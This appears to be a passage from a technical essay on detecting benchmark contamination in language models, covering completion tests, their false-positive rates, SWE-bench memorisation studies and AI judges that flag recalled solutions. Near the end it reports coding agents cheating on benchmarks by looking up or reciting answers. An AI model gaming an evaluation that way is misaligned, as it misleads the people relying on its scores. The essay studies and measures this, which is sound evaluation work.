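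They also propose a mechanism based on GRPO, the training method they used. GRPO limits how far a token's probability can usefully move in one update, to within 20% of its old value. In their analysis, random rewards push the probability back when it leaves that range. For a token with a probability of 0.5, the range is 0.4 to 0.6, and the upward and downward pushes roughly cancel. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the only pushes are upward. Random rewards therefore make tokens that were already likely even more likely.

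This mechanism would work equally well when the model is confident of an answer because it can solve the problem. The case for memorisation therefore depends on the contrast with RandomCalculation, but the two experiments differ in more than contamination. RandomCalculation contains only arithmetic, often with long decimal answers, and it needed a different reward that gives partial credit for near misses. Fresh competition problems would have made a closer comparison.

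Some of the gain on MATH-500 probably came from the model getting used to the chat format during training, rather than from memory or reasoning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% when Wu and colleagues wrapped the problems in its chat markers and 72.2% when they left the markers out. They found that much of the apparent improvement from training only brought the model up to the score it already had without the markers.

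The completion results don't depend on any of this, and they are reason enough to doubt that a rise in Qwen2.5's MATH-500 score shows that a training method teaches reasoning. Wu and colleagues recommend checking such claims on uncontaminated problems and on several model families.

### Some text is easy to guess

The same tables suggest that the test can produce false positives. Given the first 80% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed five of the 30 AIME 2025 problems exactly, and Llama 3.1 8B completed three, although both models are older than the contest.

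*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) argues that completing a training text is evidence of memorisation only if the model is less likely to complete comparable text that was not in its training data. Its extreme example is a prompt that contains a passage and an instruction to repeat it. A chat version of OLMo 2 repeated passages equally often whether or not they were in its training data, so its success with the training passages was not evidence of memorisation.

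They then ran a realistic test with 5,000 Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2's training data and 5,000 from entries dated after that data ended. The model saw 50 tokens of each passage. It correctly produced the next 10 tokens for 7.54% of the training passages, but the unseen passages gave a false-positive rate of 1.84%, so about a quarter of the apparent recall would have occurred without memorisation. When the model had to produce 50 tokens, the rates fell to 0.74% and 0.04%, so almost all of the matches were real. The 0.04% came from a single passage that turned out to be in the training data.

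To judge a single item, Cooper and colleagues compute p as Oren and colleagues do in their test of benchmark order, but with the scores of known-clean items instead of shuffled copies. Flagging an item only when p is at most 0.05 keeps the false-positive rate at or below 5%, provided the clean items resemble the tested item in everything except exposure. The number of clean items limits how strict the threshold can be. With 60 clean items, p cannot fall below 1/61, or about 1.6%, and even that threshold would wrongly flag about eight items on a 500-item benchmark if the model had memorised none of them.

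In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, a retrained model still completed about 40% of the passages deleted from its data. Cooper and colleagues don't think this makes completion poor evidence of exposure, because many of those passages had near-duplicates that stayed in the data. Their objection seems right for benchmarks, since a model trained on a problem with one word changed has still been exposed to the problem. The passages the model could still complete after the strictest filtering were mostly patterns that anyone could continue, such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment with a small OLMo 2 model and found that many of the texts the model could complete were software licences and other boilerplate.

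In another experiment, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on up to 2,000 copies of a recent text, with about half of the tokens replaced at random. No long run of words survived, so an n-gram search would have found nothing. Yet even a model with half a billion parameters could complete the original word for word. A completion test can therefore expose contamination a search of the training data would miss, including contamination a developer has deliberately disguised.

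Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, try to measure predictability directly. They write p for the prefix and s for the remainder, and count a text as memorised only if both

$$P(s \mid p) > m \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{P(s \mid p)}{P(s)} > n$$

The first condition is that the model is reasonably likely to produce the remainder of a sequence when given its prefix. The second is that the remainder is much more likely after that prefix than after others. They estimate P(s), the remainder's overall probability, by averaging its probability after 5,000 prefixes drawn at random from the training data, then compare the probability after the original prefix with P(s). A famous name may be fairly likely after many prefixes, so the ratio is low, while an obscure phrase gets a high one. In the largest models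 they tested, 55% to 90% of the sequences that passed the first condition failed the second.

That range depends on n, which Tiwari and colleagues set for each model using text they considered easy to predict. This method does not guarantee any particular false-positive rate. Their ratio is still informative, since on 50 phrases from Wikipedia articles it correlated at 0.71 with a measure that requires much more computation because it retrains the model without the phrase.

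The ratio filters out stock phrases, but it would not help with the baker problem, where the ending is easy to guess only because of the sentence before it. Hardly any random prefix leads to "How many rolls does she have left?", so P(s) is tiny and the ratio is huge.

### How often the test flags problems that models have not seen

Anand measured the problem on mathematics benchmarks, using seven open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters: two Qwen2.5 models, two Qwen3 models, Olmo 3, and two R1-Distill models, which DeepSeek built from Qwen2.5-Math. Anand tested the models on MATH-500 and on 60 AIME problems treated as clean, 30 from 2025 and 30 from 2026. All seven models are older than the 2026 contest, but three may have been trained on the 2025 problems.

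Before running the main experiment, Anand wrote down four predictions for a 60% prefix, and one of them failed:

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Every model gets more ROUGE-L flags on remainders of up to 8 words than on those of 15 or more, and for Olmo 3 the rate is at least three times as high | Held |
| A correction for style that problems share removes at least 30% of the flags | Failed: it removed 21% |
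| No model completes more than one of the 30 AIME 2026 problems exactly | Held: none completed any |
| After that correction, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct still has more flags than Olmo 3 | Held: 19.6% against 6.0% |

The length of the remainder made a large difference. These are the ROUGE-L flag rates on MATH-500 for three of the models:

| Words left after a 60% prefix | Problems | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct |
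|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 8 | 178 | 31.5% | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| 9 to 14 | 162 | 22.8% | 8.0% | 9.3% |
| 15 to 24 | 105 | 16.2% | 2.9% | 3.8% |
| 25 or more | 55 | 5.5% | 0% | 0% |

Depending on the model, between 49% and 73% of flags came from remainders of at most eight words. False positives can't explain the whole decline in flags as remainders get longer, since a long passage is also harder to recite without mistakes. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the last figure also represents only three problems. But in the other two models shown, the flags disappear once the remainder is long enough, as one would expect if most of them were guesses.

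The AIME problems give a direct measure of false positives. Anand pooled the results of all seven models, which makes 420 attempts at each prefix length:

| Prefix | Exact match | ROUGE-L of at least 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 2.1% |
| 80% | 8.6% | 13.1% |

Exact match also produced no false positives at a 40% prefix. The rate jumps at 80% because AIME problems often end with a short request such as "Find m+n", and an 80% prefix can leave only that to complete. Possible exposure to the 2025 contest doesn't explain the jump, because exact match still flagged 6.2% of attempts on the 2026 problems alone.

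Finding no false positives at 60% in 420 attempts is reassuring, but Anand's upper limit of 0.9% for the true rate treats those attempts as independent. They aren't, because seven models tried the same 60 problems, and an ending that one model can guess is often easy for the others too. If we count only the 60 problems, a true rate of up to about 5% would be compatible with seeing no false positives.

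The AIME figures may also be too low for MATH-500. AIME problems tend to be longer, so showing the model the same percentage of each problem usually leaves more words to guess. At a 60% prefix, 36% of MATH-500 problems have at most eight words left.

### Use other models to see what is guessable

Phrases that recur across problems could account for only 21% of the 384 flags, although Anand had expected them to cause many of the false positives. Anand tested this by comparing each continuation with the problem's real ending and with the endings of other problems of similar length. Shared style could account for a flag if the continuation resembled the real ending no more than it resembled the closest 1% of the others. Anand concludes that most flags on short remainders arise because the particular prefix determines its ending, as with the baker's rolls.

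If other models given the same prefix can also finish the problem, its ending is probably easy to guess. Anand divided the seven models into four families and called a flag *specific* if the model scored at least 0.75 on ROUGE-L while the median score of models from other families was below 0.5. For example, a flag on a model that scores 0.9 is specific if models from other families score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, but not if they score 0.8, 0.85 and 0.9.

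This *cross-family calibration* reduced the 384 flags to about 116. Most of those that remained belonged to the Qwen2.5 models:

| Prefix | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, all flags | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, specific flags | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, all flags | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, specific flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 13.0% | 9.8% | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| 60% | 22.6% | 11.4% | 8.0% | 1.6% |
| 80% | 35.8% | 12.0% | 18.2% | 1.8% |

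The raw rate for Qwen2.5 nearly triples as the prefix grows, but the specific rate hardly changes. The specific rate's stability is good evidence that the calibration isolates a property of the model rather than of the problems' endings, and it supports Wu and colleagues' conclusion about Qwen2.5.

A simpler correction would subtract the false-positive rate on known-clean items from the flag rate on the benchmark, as Cooper and colleagues do for Wikipedia. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at a 60% prefix, this gives 22.6% minus 6.7%, or 15.9%. The cross-family figure of 11.4% is lower, perhaps because MATH-500 endings are easier to guess than AIME endings.

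Cross-family calibration can also remove true flags. If every family memorised a popular problem, all of them will complete it and none will get a specific flag. The risk was considerable here because four of the five models used to check Qwen2.5 were Qwen models or built from one. Families with less shared history would be a better check, although all of them may have trained on a famous benchmark.

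### What the test misses

Recall can largely disappear after *distillation*, which trains one model on the outputs of another. The 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model was made by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on worked reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. In Wu and colleagues' test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of MATH-500 exactly, while the distilled model completed 2.6% at the same prefix. Specific flags for the two R1-Distill models ranged from 0.2% to 3.4% across all prefixes.

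The distilled model may still benefit from its predecessor's exposure to the problems even though it no longer recites them, in which case the test has missed the contamination. Or the further training may have erased the memory, leaving nothing to detect. Nobody has measured whether the exposure still raises the distilled models' scores. Anand cites experiments by Kocyigit and Yildirim in which later training restored the advantage from leaked items, but notes that they did not cover distillation. A proper test would distil a contaminated model and a clean one in the same way, then compare their scores on the leaked problems.

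Other kinds of post-training also suppress recitation. Wu and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen3 before and after post-training. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, the largest model completed the rest exactly 43.6% of the time before post-training and 7.4% after. The rate fell from 32.0% to 5.8% for the middle model and from 21.8% to 5.2% for the smallest. All the models in Anand's audit had gone through some kind of post-training, so we can't infer much from their low rates about what their base models had memorised.

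Anand checked whether the test flagged Olmo 3 more often on problems that appear in training text. Olmo 3's developers removed matches with MATH from the later stages of training but not from pretraining. Anand searched for MATH-500 passages in the data of Olmo 3's predecessor and in a large public collection of web text. Of the 346 problems long enough to check, 183 had a 15-word passage in the predecessor's data. The test flagged 1 of the 28 problems found in the web collection and 16 of the 163 found in neither source. If exposure caused the flags, the test should have flagged problems that appear in such data more often.

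This suggests that Olmo 3's flags mostly reflect guessable endings, and so does the fact that almost all of them disappeared after calibration. We still can't tell how many memorised problems the test missed, because the search used a stand-in for the real training data, and with only 28 exposed problems, one flag more or less changes the rate by almost four percentage points.

Greedy decoding can also miss memorised text. If a model gives the right word a probability of 45% and a wrong one 50%, it writes the wrong word, and exact match records a failure. Cooper and colleagues avoided this by calculating the probability of each passage directly. Llama 3.1 70B gave passages covering 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* a higher probability than any comparable passage in a later book by the same author. Only 12.3% of the novel would be likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts, so someone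 who could only read the model's outputs would miss most of what it had memorised.

### Choices for a tester

Anand recommends a prefix of at most 60% of the problem, since even exact match becomes unreliable at 80%. A 40% prefix leaves more text to check but gives the model less context. When Wu and colleagues shortened the prefix from 60% to 40%, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's exact-match rate on MATH-500 fell from 54.6% to 39.2%. A tester who wants few false alarms might accept the lower rate.

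Anand suggests that the remainder should have at least 15 words. With a 60% prefix, this rule would exclude 340 of the 500 problems in MATH-500 as too short, so a tester may prefer to use a shorter prefix or report the results separately for each length of remainder.

Exact match is a safer main score than ROUGE-L, but it misses copies that a developer reworded or reformatted. ROUGE-L can catch some of these, but its 0.75 threshold is arbitrary. A tester should set the threshold using known-clean items that resemble the benchmark in style and length, and publish the false-positive rate with the result. The tester should also give the same prefixes to other developers' models to see which endings are easy to guess. If the base model is available, it is worth testing too, because post-training may have hidden what the model can recall. Whatever the settings, a low flag rate is only weak evidence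 that a model is clean.

The tester must also decide which text to cut. A model that completes a problem's statement has probably seen that statement, but the statement may have circulated without its solution. Xu and colleagues distinguish between a leak of the question alone and a leak of the question with its answer, and only the second gives a model a solution to memorise. A correct answer to a partial problem doesn't prove that the model memorised the solution either. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, Qwen2.5-7B first supplied the missing part of the question and then worked through to the answer, which it may have calculated rather than recalled.

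To test for recall of the solution, the tester can give the model the whole problem and the first part of the reference solution, then check whether it writes the rest. The risk of mistaking a predictable completion for recall is even greater here, because the model may be able to work out much of a correct solution from the problem. SWE-bench also requires a separate test for solutions, since a model that can complete the text of an issue may not have memorised the patch that fixed it.

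## Question the model about solutions it should not know

An auditor can test whether a model has memorised a bug fix by withholding something a programmer would need, such as the project's code, and checking whether the model still gives correct details of the fix. Such details suggest recall only if the model could not have inferred them from the rest of the prompt. These tests therefore need a comparison with similar problems the model has not seen.

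### Name the buggy file without seeing the project

Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, asked ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic which file a programmer would have to change to fix a bug. The prompt contained the project's name and the issue text, but no code or list of files. An answer was correct if it exactly matched the path of any file in the gold patch. On SWE-bench Verified, the models got between 60% and 76% right, and OpenAI's o3 did best.

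Models might know popular projects well enough to work out where a bug must be without having memorised the solution. Liang and colleagues therefore ran the same test on 200 SWE-bench items outside Verified, 217 recent issues from the SWE-bench projects, and 245 issues from seven other popular Python projects, including NumPy, pandas and PyTorch.

| Model | Verified | Other SWE-bench items | Recent issues, same projects | Other popular projects |
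|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76% | 69% | 59% | 55% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 73% | 71% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 57% | 43% | 47% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60% | 59% | 44% | 47% |
| Range for all ten models | 60–76% | 57–71% | 43–59% | 46–56% |

(The paper's abstract gives 53% as the highest score on other projects, but its chart shows 56%.)

Every model scored between 14 and 22 points lower on recent issues from Django and the other Verified source projects than on Verified itself. If the models did well on Verified only because they know those projects, they should have done about as well on the recent issues. They also found the recent issues no easier than issues from NumPy or pandas. Liang and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised individual items and become biased towards the SWE-bench projects, but these results support only the first conclusion.

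Some issues mention the file's path. When Liang and colleagues removed all issues containing paths or import statements, o3's score on Verified fell only to 70%, and the gap between Verified and the recent issues widened slightly, to 16–24 points.

Another possible cause is that developers screened the Verified issues for clarity. But the models also scored 9 to 19 points higher on the other SWE-bench items, which didn't pass that screening, than on the recent issues. This is probably the study's fairest comparison, because the two sets come from the same projects and differ mainly in age. Liang and colleagues take the small gap between Verified and the other SWE-bench items as a sign that models have seen the famous subset more often, but this is weaker evidence, because clearer issues would have the same effect.

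A model may name the right files more often for older issues because it trained on those issues and their fixes, or only because it knows the projects as they stood a few years ago. Projects add and rename files, and a model can't name a file that did not exist when its training data ended. The mix of projects may also differ, since Verified draws many of its issues from Django, where folder names often match the feature an issue concerns. Comparing old and recent issues within each project, for files that have not moved, would help separate these causes.

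The paper's largest gap, 47 points, is weak evidence of memorisation because it comes from a comparison with projects in a different programming language, C#. Scores were also low on RefactorBench, a set of code-restructuring tasks, but its instructions average 15 tokens, compared with 451 for a Verified issue.

### A list of files removes much of the gap

Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, ran a similar test on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They compared Verified with 500 issues from five other popular projects in a collection called BeetleBox, and with recent issues from SWE-rebench, a benchmark that keeps adding new problems. In one version the models saw only the issue. In the other they also saw a list of the project's files, though not the contents. These are the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

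| Problems | At least one correct file, issue only | At least one correct file, with file list | Every correct file, issue only | Every correct file, with file list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 72.8% | 83.6% | 65.0% | 76.0% |
| BeetleBox | 43.0% | 68.6% | 12.2% | 21.0% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 34.9% | 87.2% | 17.4% | 43.1% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 34.0% | 74.0% | 12.0% | 28.0% |

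The paper's headline claim is that the models were six times better at finding the edited files on Verified. That figure compares Verified with BeetleBox when the model had to name every file in the fix, but the actual ratio is closer to five. Naming every file is much harder when a fix touches several, which favours Verified because many of its fixes are very small. When one correct file was enough, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did 1.7 times as well on Verified as on BeetleBox.

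When given the file list, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found a correct file slightly more often on the January 2025 issues than on Verified. The bugs in Verified were therefore not much easier to locate once the model knew which files existed. Much of the advantage in the issue-only test seems to come from knowing the projects' layout, which a model could learn from the code without seeing the fixes. The numbers are rough because the two SWE-rebench sets contain only 109 and 50 issues.

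Prathifkumar and colleagues argue that a model that had learned the layout of popular projects should also do well on BeetleBox. But models may know some popular projects much better than others, and the study includes no recent issues from the Verified projects. Liang and colleagues' comparison is better evidence on this point.

### Rewrite a function that the model cannot see

A file name is only a small part of a solution, so Liang and colleagues also tested whether eight of the models could reproduce the repaired code. They deleted the functions containing the bug from each file that the gold patch changed. They then gave the model the issue, the rest of the file and the names of the missing functions, and asked it to write those functions in full. Finally, they calculated what share of the five-token sequences in the model's version also occurred in the real repaired function.

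Claude 4 Opus had the highest overlap, at 34.9% on Verified. Its overlap was 28.7% on other SWE-bench items, 18.2% on recent issues from the same projects and 13.9% on other popular projects. At the low end, o3-mini had an overlap of 3.6% on Verified.

A repaired function usually shares most of its code with the buggy one, which may have been public for years, so overlap with the repaired version could come from remembering the old code. An appendix to the paper compares each answer with both versions. On Verified, Claude 4 Opus's overlap with the buggy function was about 29%, only 6.2 points lower than its overlap with the repaired one. Most of the headline figure therefore reflects code that existed before the fix.

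The remaining few points may still reflect memorised fixes. On recent issues, six of the eight models matched the buggy version more closely than the fixed one, although they could work out the repair from the issue just as well. This comparison tests for memorised fixes more directly than the raw overlap does, but the effect is small.

In their third test, a partial-prompt test on code, Liang and colleagues showed each model the lines before each change in the gold patch and checked whether it wrote the changed lines exactly. An item counted if the model reproduced at least one block of changes. The share of items that counted ranged from 11.7% for o3-mini to 31.6% for Claude 4 Opus. They ran this test only on Verified, so we can't tell how often a model would guess such lines in code it had never seen. A block may be a single line, and a fix with several blocks gives the model several chances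 to match one. The rate rose with each generation of Claude. Liang and colleagues attribute this to growing memorisation, but a model that is better at programming would also guess more lines correctly.

### How OpenAI questioned three models

OpenAI began its own investigation after GPT-5.2 solved 31 Verified items that the company considered almost impossible. Another clue was the model's knowledge of the `edit_only` parameter in django-14725. OpenAI then set up an automated questioner to look for similar knowledge in GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each Verified item, the procedure was:

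1. OpenAI gave the questioner, GPT-5, the item's ID, its description, the gold patch and the tests.
2. GPT-5 questioned the target model for up to 15 turns. It could rewrite the target's instructions, change its questions and supply the opening words of the target's reply. It adapted its approach to the earlier answers.
3. After each turn, a judge model assessed how much new information about the item the target had supplied and graded the contamination from "none" to "strong".
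4. For each strong result, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not given away too much of the answer.
5. People reviewed the strong examples that OpenAI chose to publish.

This is a much more persistent search than a fixed set of questions, but it is riskier because the questioner knows the answer and can steer the target towards it without stating it. So the second judge has to catch hints as well as obvious leaks.

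### A published example that proves less than it seems to

The example for GPT-5.2 is the item django-11451. GPT-5 described the task as a memory game, gave the item's ID and quoted most of the issue's title ("shouldn't make a database query when username is None"). GPT-5.2 replied with the full title, the right file and method, and a patch that makes Django's login function return immediately if the username or the password is missing. OpenAI describes this patch as the exact gold patch.

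Much of it follows from the hint. If the function should not query the database when there is no username, the natural fix is to return early when the username is missing. The hint omits the method's name, `ModelBackend.authenticate()`, but someone who knows Django could probably guess that the function is the one that checks logins. The patch's only real addition is a check for a missing password, which is natural to include in a login function.

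The patch is also not exactly right, because GPT-5.2 put the same two lines as the gold patch too early in the function. Some projects have users log in with something other than a username, such as an email address. Django's function first looks up that value, and the gold patch checks for missing credentials afterwards. GPT-5.2's version checks before that lookup, so it would reject those users.

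Even a perfect copy of the patch would not show that GPT-5.2 had seen it, because the model may have learned the fix from the public bug report behind the item. In that report, *ModelBackend.authenticate() shouldn't make a database query when username is None*, Augustin proposed the same two lines and showed where they belonged. Models that take the benchmark normally are also given the report's text, so remembering the solution would help them little on this item.

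In the Claude Opus 4.5 example, which concerns the astronomy library Astropy, the model quoted a code comment word for word, along with the four lines below it. The exact comment is good evidence of memorisation, but the gold patch deletes those lines. The model had recalled the code from before the fix, which it would see anyway when it attempted the item. GPT-5 had also revealed in its question that the pull request stopped an automatic conversion and that the relevant code had a comment above it.

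Gemini 3 Flash produced the most convincing result. GPT-5 prompted it for the task and the patch, giving only the ID of django-11099, the item about usernames ending in a line break. Gemini described the bug and wrote the correct change to both patterns, with the right line numbers. The fix is easy to guess from the issue, but the ID contains no information about the bug, so Gemini must have learned to associate the ID with the issue or the patch during training.

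### What OpenAI did not publish

OpenAI reported that all three models could reproduce the gold patch or specific wording from the issue for some items. It did not publish how many items produced strong results for each model, or how often either judge was wrong. It also said that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but gave no figures. The audit therefore shows that Verified is contaminated, but not how much contamination affects any model's score.

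The results are harder to interpret because OpenAI did not run the same questioner on known-clean items, which would have shown how often 15 turns of questioning can lead a model to guess correctly. Chen and colleagues' results, which came from human questioners, need the same check.

*Identity or Evidence?* (2026) asked a model for the recorded outcomes of 286 pairs from a life-science benchmark and allowed it to answer that it didn't know. As a control, the test included 32 pairs absent from the records. The model claimed to recognise 73.4% of the benchmark pairs and 2 of the 32 absent ones (6.3%). The control sample is small, but it's enough to show that the model was not simply claiming to recognise everything.

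### Why OpenAI withdrew SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI criticised the benchmark for flawed items as well as contamination. It had at least six engineers review each of 138 items that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these items. Some had tests that required a particular implementation, such as a function called `get_annotation` that does not appear in the issue. Others had tests for features that were not requested in the issue.

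That makes about 82 flawed items, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If none of them can be solved without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most about 83.6%. The best reported score was already 80.9%.

A capable model may not need to remember anything to solve a well-specified item, but remembering may be almost the only way to pass an item with a hidden requirement. As scores approach the limit, differences between models therefore depend increasingly on memory. The 31 suspicious items that GPT-5.2 solved are worth 6.2 percentage points, more than enough to change a ranking of leading models. Recall on those items contributed at most 6.2 points, and possibly less, since a model can sometimes guess the name of a function.

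OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro when it dropped SWE-Bench Verified. Its questioner had found fewer and milder signs of contamination in Pro, and no model reproduced a complete gold patch. In the Latent Space interview *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, OpenAI researcher Olivia Watkins described the evidence as very light familiarity with one or two of the source projects.

This result is a partial control for the Verified audit, because it shows that the questioner could not extract strong evidence from every public benchmark. But Pro's solutions are harder to recite. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) report that the typical patch is 14 lines for Verified and 170 for Pro. A model is less likely to guess or recall 170 lines exactly, even if it has seen both patches equally often.

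OpenAI later withdrew its recommendation of Pro as well, for a different reason. After an audit, it estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of Pro's tasks were broken, mostly because of faulty tests or unclear instructions.

### Models that can recite may not do so in ordinary use

OpenAI's questioner measured what a model would reveal under deliberate attempts at extraction, but a benchmark score depends on what the model writes without being asked to recite anything. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) measured both deliberate extraction and unprompted recitation in the same models.

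They used three open models: Comma, with 7 billion parameters; DFM Decoder, a version of Comma with further training, mostly on Danish; and the larger OLMo 3 32B. Each was a base model, without post-training. The researchers searched the full training data for passages from every output. For each model and collection of training text, they generated 10,000 outputs from each of five kinds of prompt:

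- no text at all
- one common word, such as "The"
- an everyday sentence
- a sentence from an unseen source that resembled the training data
- the first 50 tokens of a training document

They removed any everyday or similar sentence that occurred in the training data. The last kind of prompt tests ability, because it is designed to make the model recite. The others test tendency. The table shows how often an output contained at least 50 consecutive tokens from the training data:

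| Prompt | Outputs with a long copied passage |
|---|---|
| Everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| Sentence resembling the training data | 1.4–2.8% |
| Start of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| No text | 1.9–41.4% |

To compare the two, Barmina and colleagues define a propensity score. If $f_p$ is the rate of copying with an ordinary prompt and $f_c$ is the rate when the prompt is the start of a training document, then

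$$PM = \frac{f_p}{f_p + f_c}$$

A score of 0.5 means the model copies equally often in both cases. For sentence prompts, scores based on long passages ranged from 0.035 to 0.220, so the models could copy much more than they normally did.

Without a prompt, OLMo 3 produced a long copied passage in 41.4% of outputs, for a score of 0.82, compared with 9.0% of outputs when it received the start of a training document. Most of the copied text appears many times in the training data. In a sample of 100 matching outputs, 72 were code or coding exercises. Asking a model to continue random training documents therefore doesn't set an upper limit on how much it will copy in other settings.

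Giving a model several tries at each benchmark item also gives it more chances to recall the answer. At least one of ten outputs contained a long copied passage for 3.3% to 7.2% of everyday sentences, and for 21.1% to 35.9% of the prompts taken from training documents.

A SWE-bench prompt contains a public issue and the agent reads public code, both of which may be in the training data. In that respect, an honest attempt is more like the test designed to trigger recitation than like continuing an everyday sentence. Barmina and colleagues did not test this kind of prompt or any model trained as an assistant, so their percentages don't transfer to coding agents and don't show that models rarely recite solutions when they take a benchmark normally.

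Evidence from agents is mixed. In *E2E-SWE*, the models built codebases without being asked to recall anything. More than 75% of Claude Fable 5's code overlapped with the original project on 13 of 186 tasks, and the highest overlap was 98%. Eight other models never exceeded 50%. They may have memorised less, or they may have memorised as much but written their own code anyway.

Cuadron and Gupta's results show that a model can recite a benchmark solution yet write a largely different one when it solves the task. When they probed Claude Opus 5.5 directly, it continued 19.2% of their benchmark's code changes almost word for word. It reproduced 27 exactly, but its own solutions to those tasks contained only 20% of the original lines on average. The benchmark may have contributed to this difference, because agents worked from newly written specifications and built on their own earlier code, where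 the original lines might not fit. Still, an auditor who discounted every task whose solution this model could recite would probably reject many solutions that it had not copied.

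## Use an AI judge to label attempts as memorised

Testers can check whether memory affected a score by reading the attempts that produced it. This avoids confusing what a model can recite with what it wrote during the test, but it takes a lot of reading. Five attempts at each of SWE-bench Verified's 500 items produce 2,500 patches per model, and each patch may come with a long transcript of the agent's reasoning and commands. Testers therefore often use an *AI judge*, a language model that reads each attempt and labels it as memorised or not. Two judges can label the same attempt differently just because their designers gave them different material or told them to ignore different things.

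### What the judge reads

An AI judge is cheapest to run when it gets only the model's final patch and the gold patch, because both are usually short. This design also works when nobody kept the transcript, but the patches don't show how the model arrived at its solution.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview gives an example of why this matters. On one SWE-bench problem, the model worked out a solution, built it and tested it. It seemed to recall the real fix only at the end, and its final patch contained the exact helper functions from the gold patch. A judge that compared the patches would probably flag this attempt, correctly, as showing memorisation. But if the model's earlier solution would have passed the hidden tests, the model did not solve the problem from memory.

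A judge that reads the whole transcript could detect this. But it has to process much more text, some of which may be misleading because a model's description of its own reasoning isn't always accurate.

Jain reports that Cursor had an AI judge look for retrieved fixes, and gave it the problem and a record of everything the agent did, but not whether the attempt passed. Hiding the result is sensible, because a judge told that an agent solved a very hard problem might treat the success itself as suspicious.

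An AI judge usually needs the reference solution to detect recall, because otherwise it can recognise a recalled detail only if it learned the real fix in training. The reference lets the judge check exact wording, but it may also lead the judge to treat every resemblance as evidence of memorisation.

### What counts as evidence

The best evidence of memorisation is a match with the known solution that nothing in the problem would lead the model to produce. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) describes how the security company Endor Labs reviewed coding agents' work on a benchmark that tests whether their changes to open-source projects are both functional and secure. The strongest signs of recall were long comments copied from the real fix, along with its unusual phrasing, typos and exact names of configuration settings. Some patches contained the catalogue numbers of publicly known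 security flaws, although the task did not mention them.

In one attempt on a file-handling package for the Plone publishing system, the agent's patch reproduced a comment from the real fix: "You can control which mimetypes may be shown inline". A programmer who hadn't seen the fix might well restrict the same file types, but would be unlikely to explain the restriction in the same words.

The judge also needs instructions on which details to ignore. In django-11099, the item about usernames ending in a line break, replacing `$` with `\Z` is close to the only sensible fix, so finding it in a patch is almost no evidence of memorisation. The same is true of details that appear in the prompt or in files the agent read.

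Relying on copied comments can bias comparisons between models, because a model that writes few comments leaves less evidence of recall even if it has memorised just as many solutions. Compagna reports that Claude models accounted for most of the highest counts of confirmed cheating, which included lookups as well as recall. These models may have recalled more solutions, but the review would also have detected recall more easily in models that write long comments.

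### Labels and probabilities

Cursor's judge classified each attempt as having retrieved the answer or not. A yes-or-no label is easy to count, but it treats a faint hint and a copied patch alike. Chen and colleagues used four levels in their study of Verified issues:

- no useful recall
- recall of the affected files or of names in the code
- recall of the logic of the repair
- recall of actual patch lines or details of the tests

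Human experts assigned these levels, but an AI judge could use the same scale. With this scale, a tester would count a model that has memorised only which file to edit separately from one that has memorised what to write there.

A judge can also return the probability that an attempt is memorised, which lets the tester choose a threshold afterwards and show how the results change with it. But a score of 0.7 doesn't necessarily mean that 70% of such attempts are memorised. The tester would have to check the scores against attempts whose true status is known.

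### Several attempts at the same item

Testers often run a model several times on each item, and a judge may flag only one of the attempts. One option is to penalise only that attempt. Anthropic does this when a model looks up answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert-level questions. Claude Opus 4.6 reviews every transcript from the version of the test that allows web searches, and Anthropic marks an answer wrong if the model is confirmed to have retrieved it from a source about the test.

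The alternative is to discard the whole item if any attempt is flagged. This makes sense for memorisation, because a model that recalled a solution once may have used it in other attempts without leaving obvious traces. The drawback is that false positives accumulate. If the judge wrongly flags a share f of clean attempts, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that a clean item receives at least one flag in k attempts is

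$$1-(1-f)^k$$

Suppose three models each attempt every item five times, the judge wrongly flags 1% of clean attempts, and the tester discards any item with a flagged attempt. If the judge's errors were independent, the tester would discard about 14% of clean items. In practice the figure should be lower, because a judge's mistakes tend to fall on the same items. For example, the judge may flag every attempt at an item whose fix is easy to guess. Requiring two flagged attempts would lower the rate to about 1% under the same assumptions, but the tester would miss items where a model visibly recalled the solution in only one attempt.

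### Anthropic's auditor for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic built its auditor to screen SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, which contains problems in nine programming languages. The auditor is itself a Claude model, and the procedure works like this:

1. The auditor compares the patch from each attempt with the gold patch and returns a probability from 0 to 1 that the model memorised it.
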